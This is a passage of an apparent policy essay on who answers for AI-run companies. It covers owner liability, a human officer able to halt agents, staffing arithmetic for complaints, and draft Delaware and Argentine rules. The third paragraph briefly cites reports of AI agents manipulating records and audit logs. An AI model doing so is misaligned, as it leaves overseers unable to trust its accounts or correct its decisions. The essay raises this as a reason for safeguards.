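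The owner can at least defend her decision to put money into a business that no person manages. She can also close the company, but that is a clumsy way to correct one refund. Her protection from liability gives her a reason to stay uninvolved, whereas an answerable person needs to be involved enough to learn something about what the business does. On Kiener's account, an owner who chose the agent and its purpose may well owe an answer to the people it harms. The law would then protect her from having to pay them, and nobody would enforce her duty to give them reasons.

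Only the officer can give the kind of answer the earlier cases called for. Her instructions would serve as the agenda that Baum and colleagues describe for the email agent, and the records would show whether the agents had followed it. If asked about a ruined supplier, she might explain that she had let the agents cancel contracts after two late deliveries, defend or abandon that rule, and restore the contract. She still could not explain everything the agents did, but she could tell the supplier whether his case fell under her rule and correct the decision if it did not.

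A job description that lets the officer halt the agents is not enough if the owner can dismiss her for doing so, because the owner then has the real power to halt them. The agents must also be unable to alter the records. Delaware's draft has the AI manager document its own actions, and Fasken notes recent reports of AI agents manipulating records and audit logs. An officer who relies on such a log is relying on the system's own account of what it did, as Abarca relied on SABIS's assurances.

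The arithmetic is also a reason not to fix the number of humans at one. With a 2% challenge rate, one officer who did nothing but answer complaints could serve a company that makes 16,000 decisions a month if its records are good, or 4,000 if they are poor. Either way, she would have no time left to write instructions or look for patterns. A company that makes 40,000 decisions a month needs her and at least two or three others who can reverse decisions under her rules. Lawmakers could instead require a company to answer every challenge within a month and to slow its agents down whenever it falls behind. The company would then have a reason to improve its records, since better records would let it make more decisions with the same staff. It would also have a reason to discourage complaints, so a regulator would have to check how easily people can make them.

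Under the second Argentine bill, if an automated company leaves the post of responsible human empty for more than 30 days, the limit on liability no longer covers obligations that arise during the vacancy. The administrators and any owners who allowed the vacancy must then pay those debts themselves, which should encourage them to fill the post quickly. Delaware's draft also has a 30-day rule, but it applies to a missing AI manager. The sandbox committee could still require an officer, because the draft lets it attach conditions to any approval. The first applicants would then have to name the officer before their agents signed a contract.
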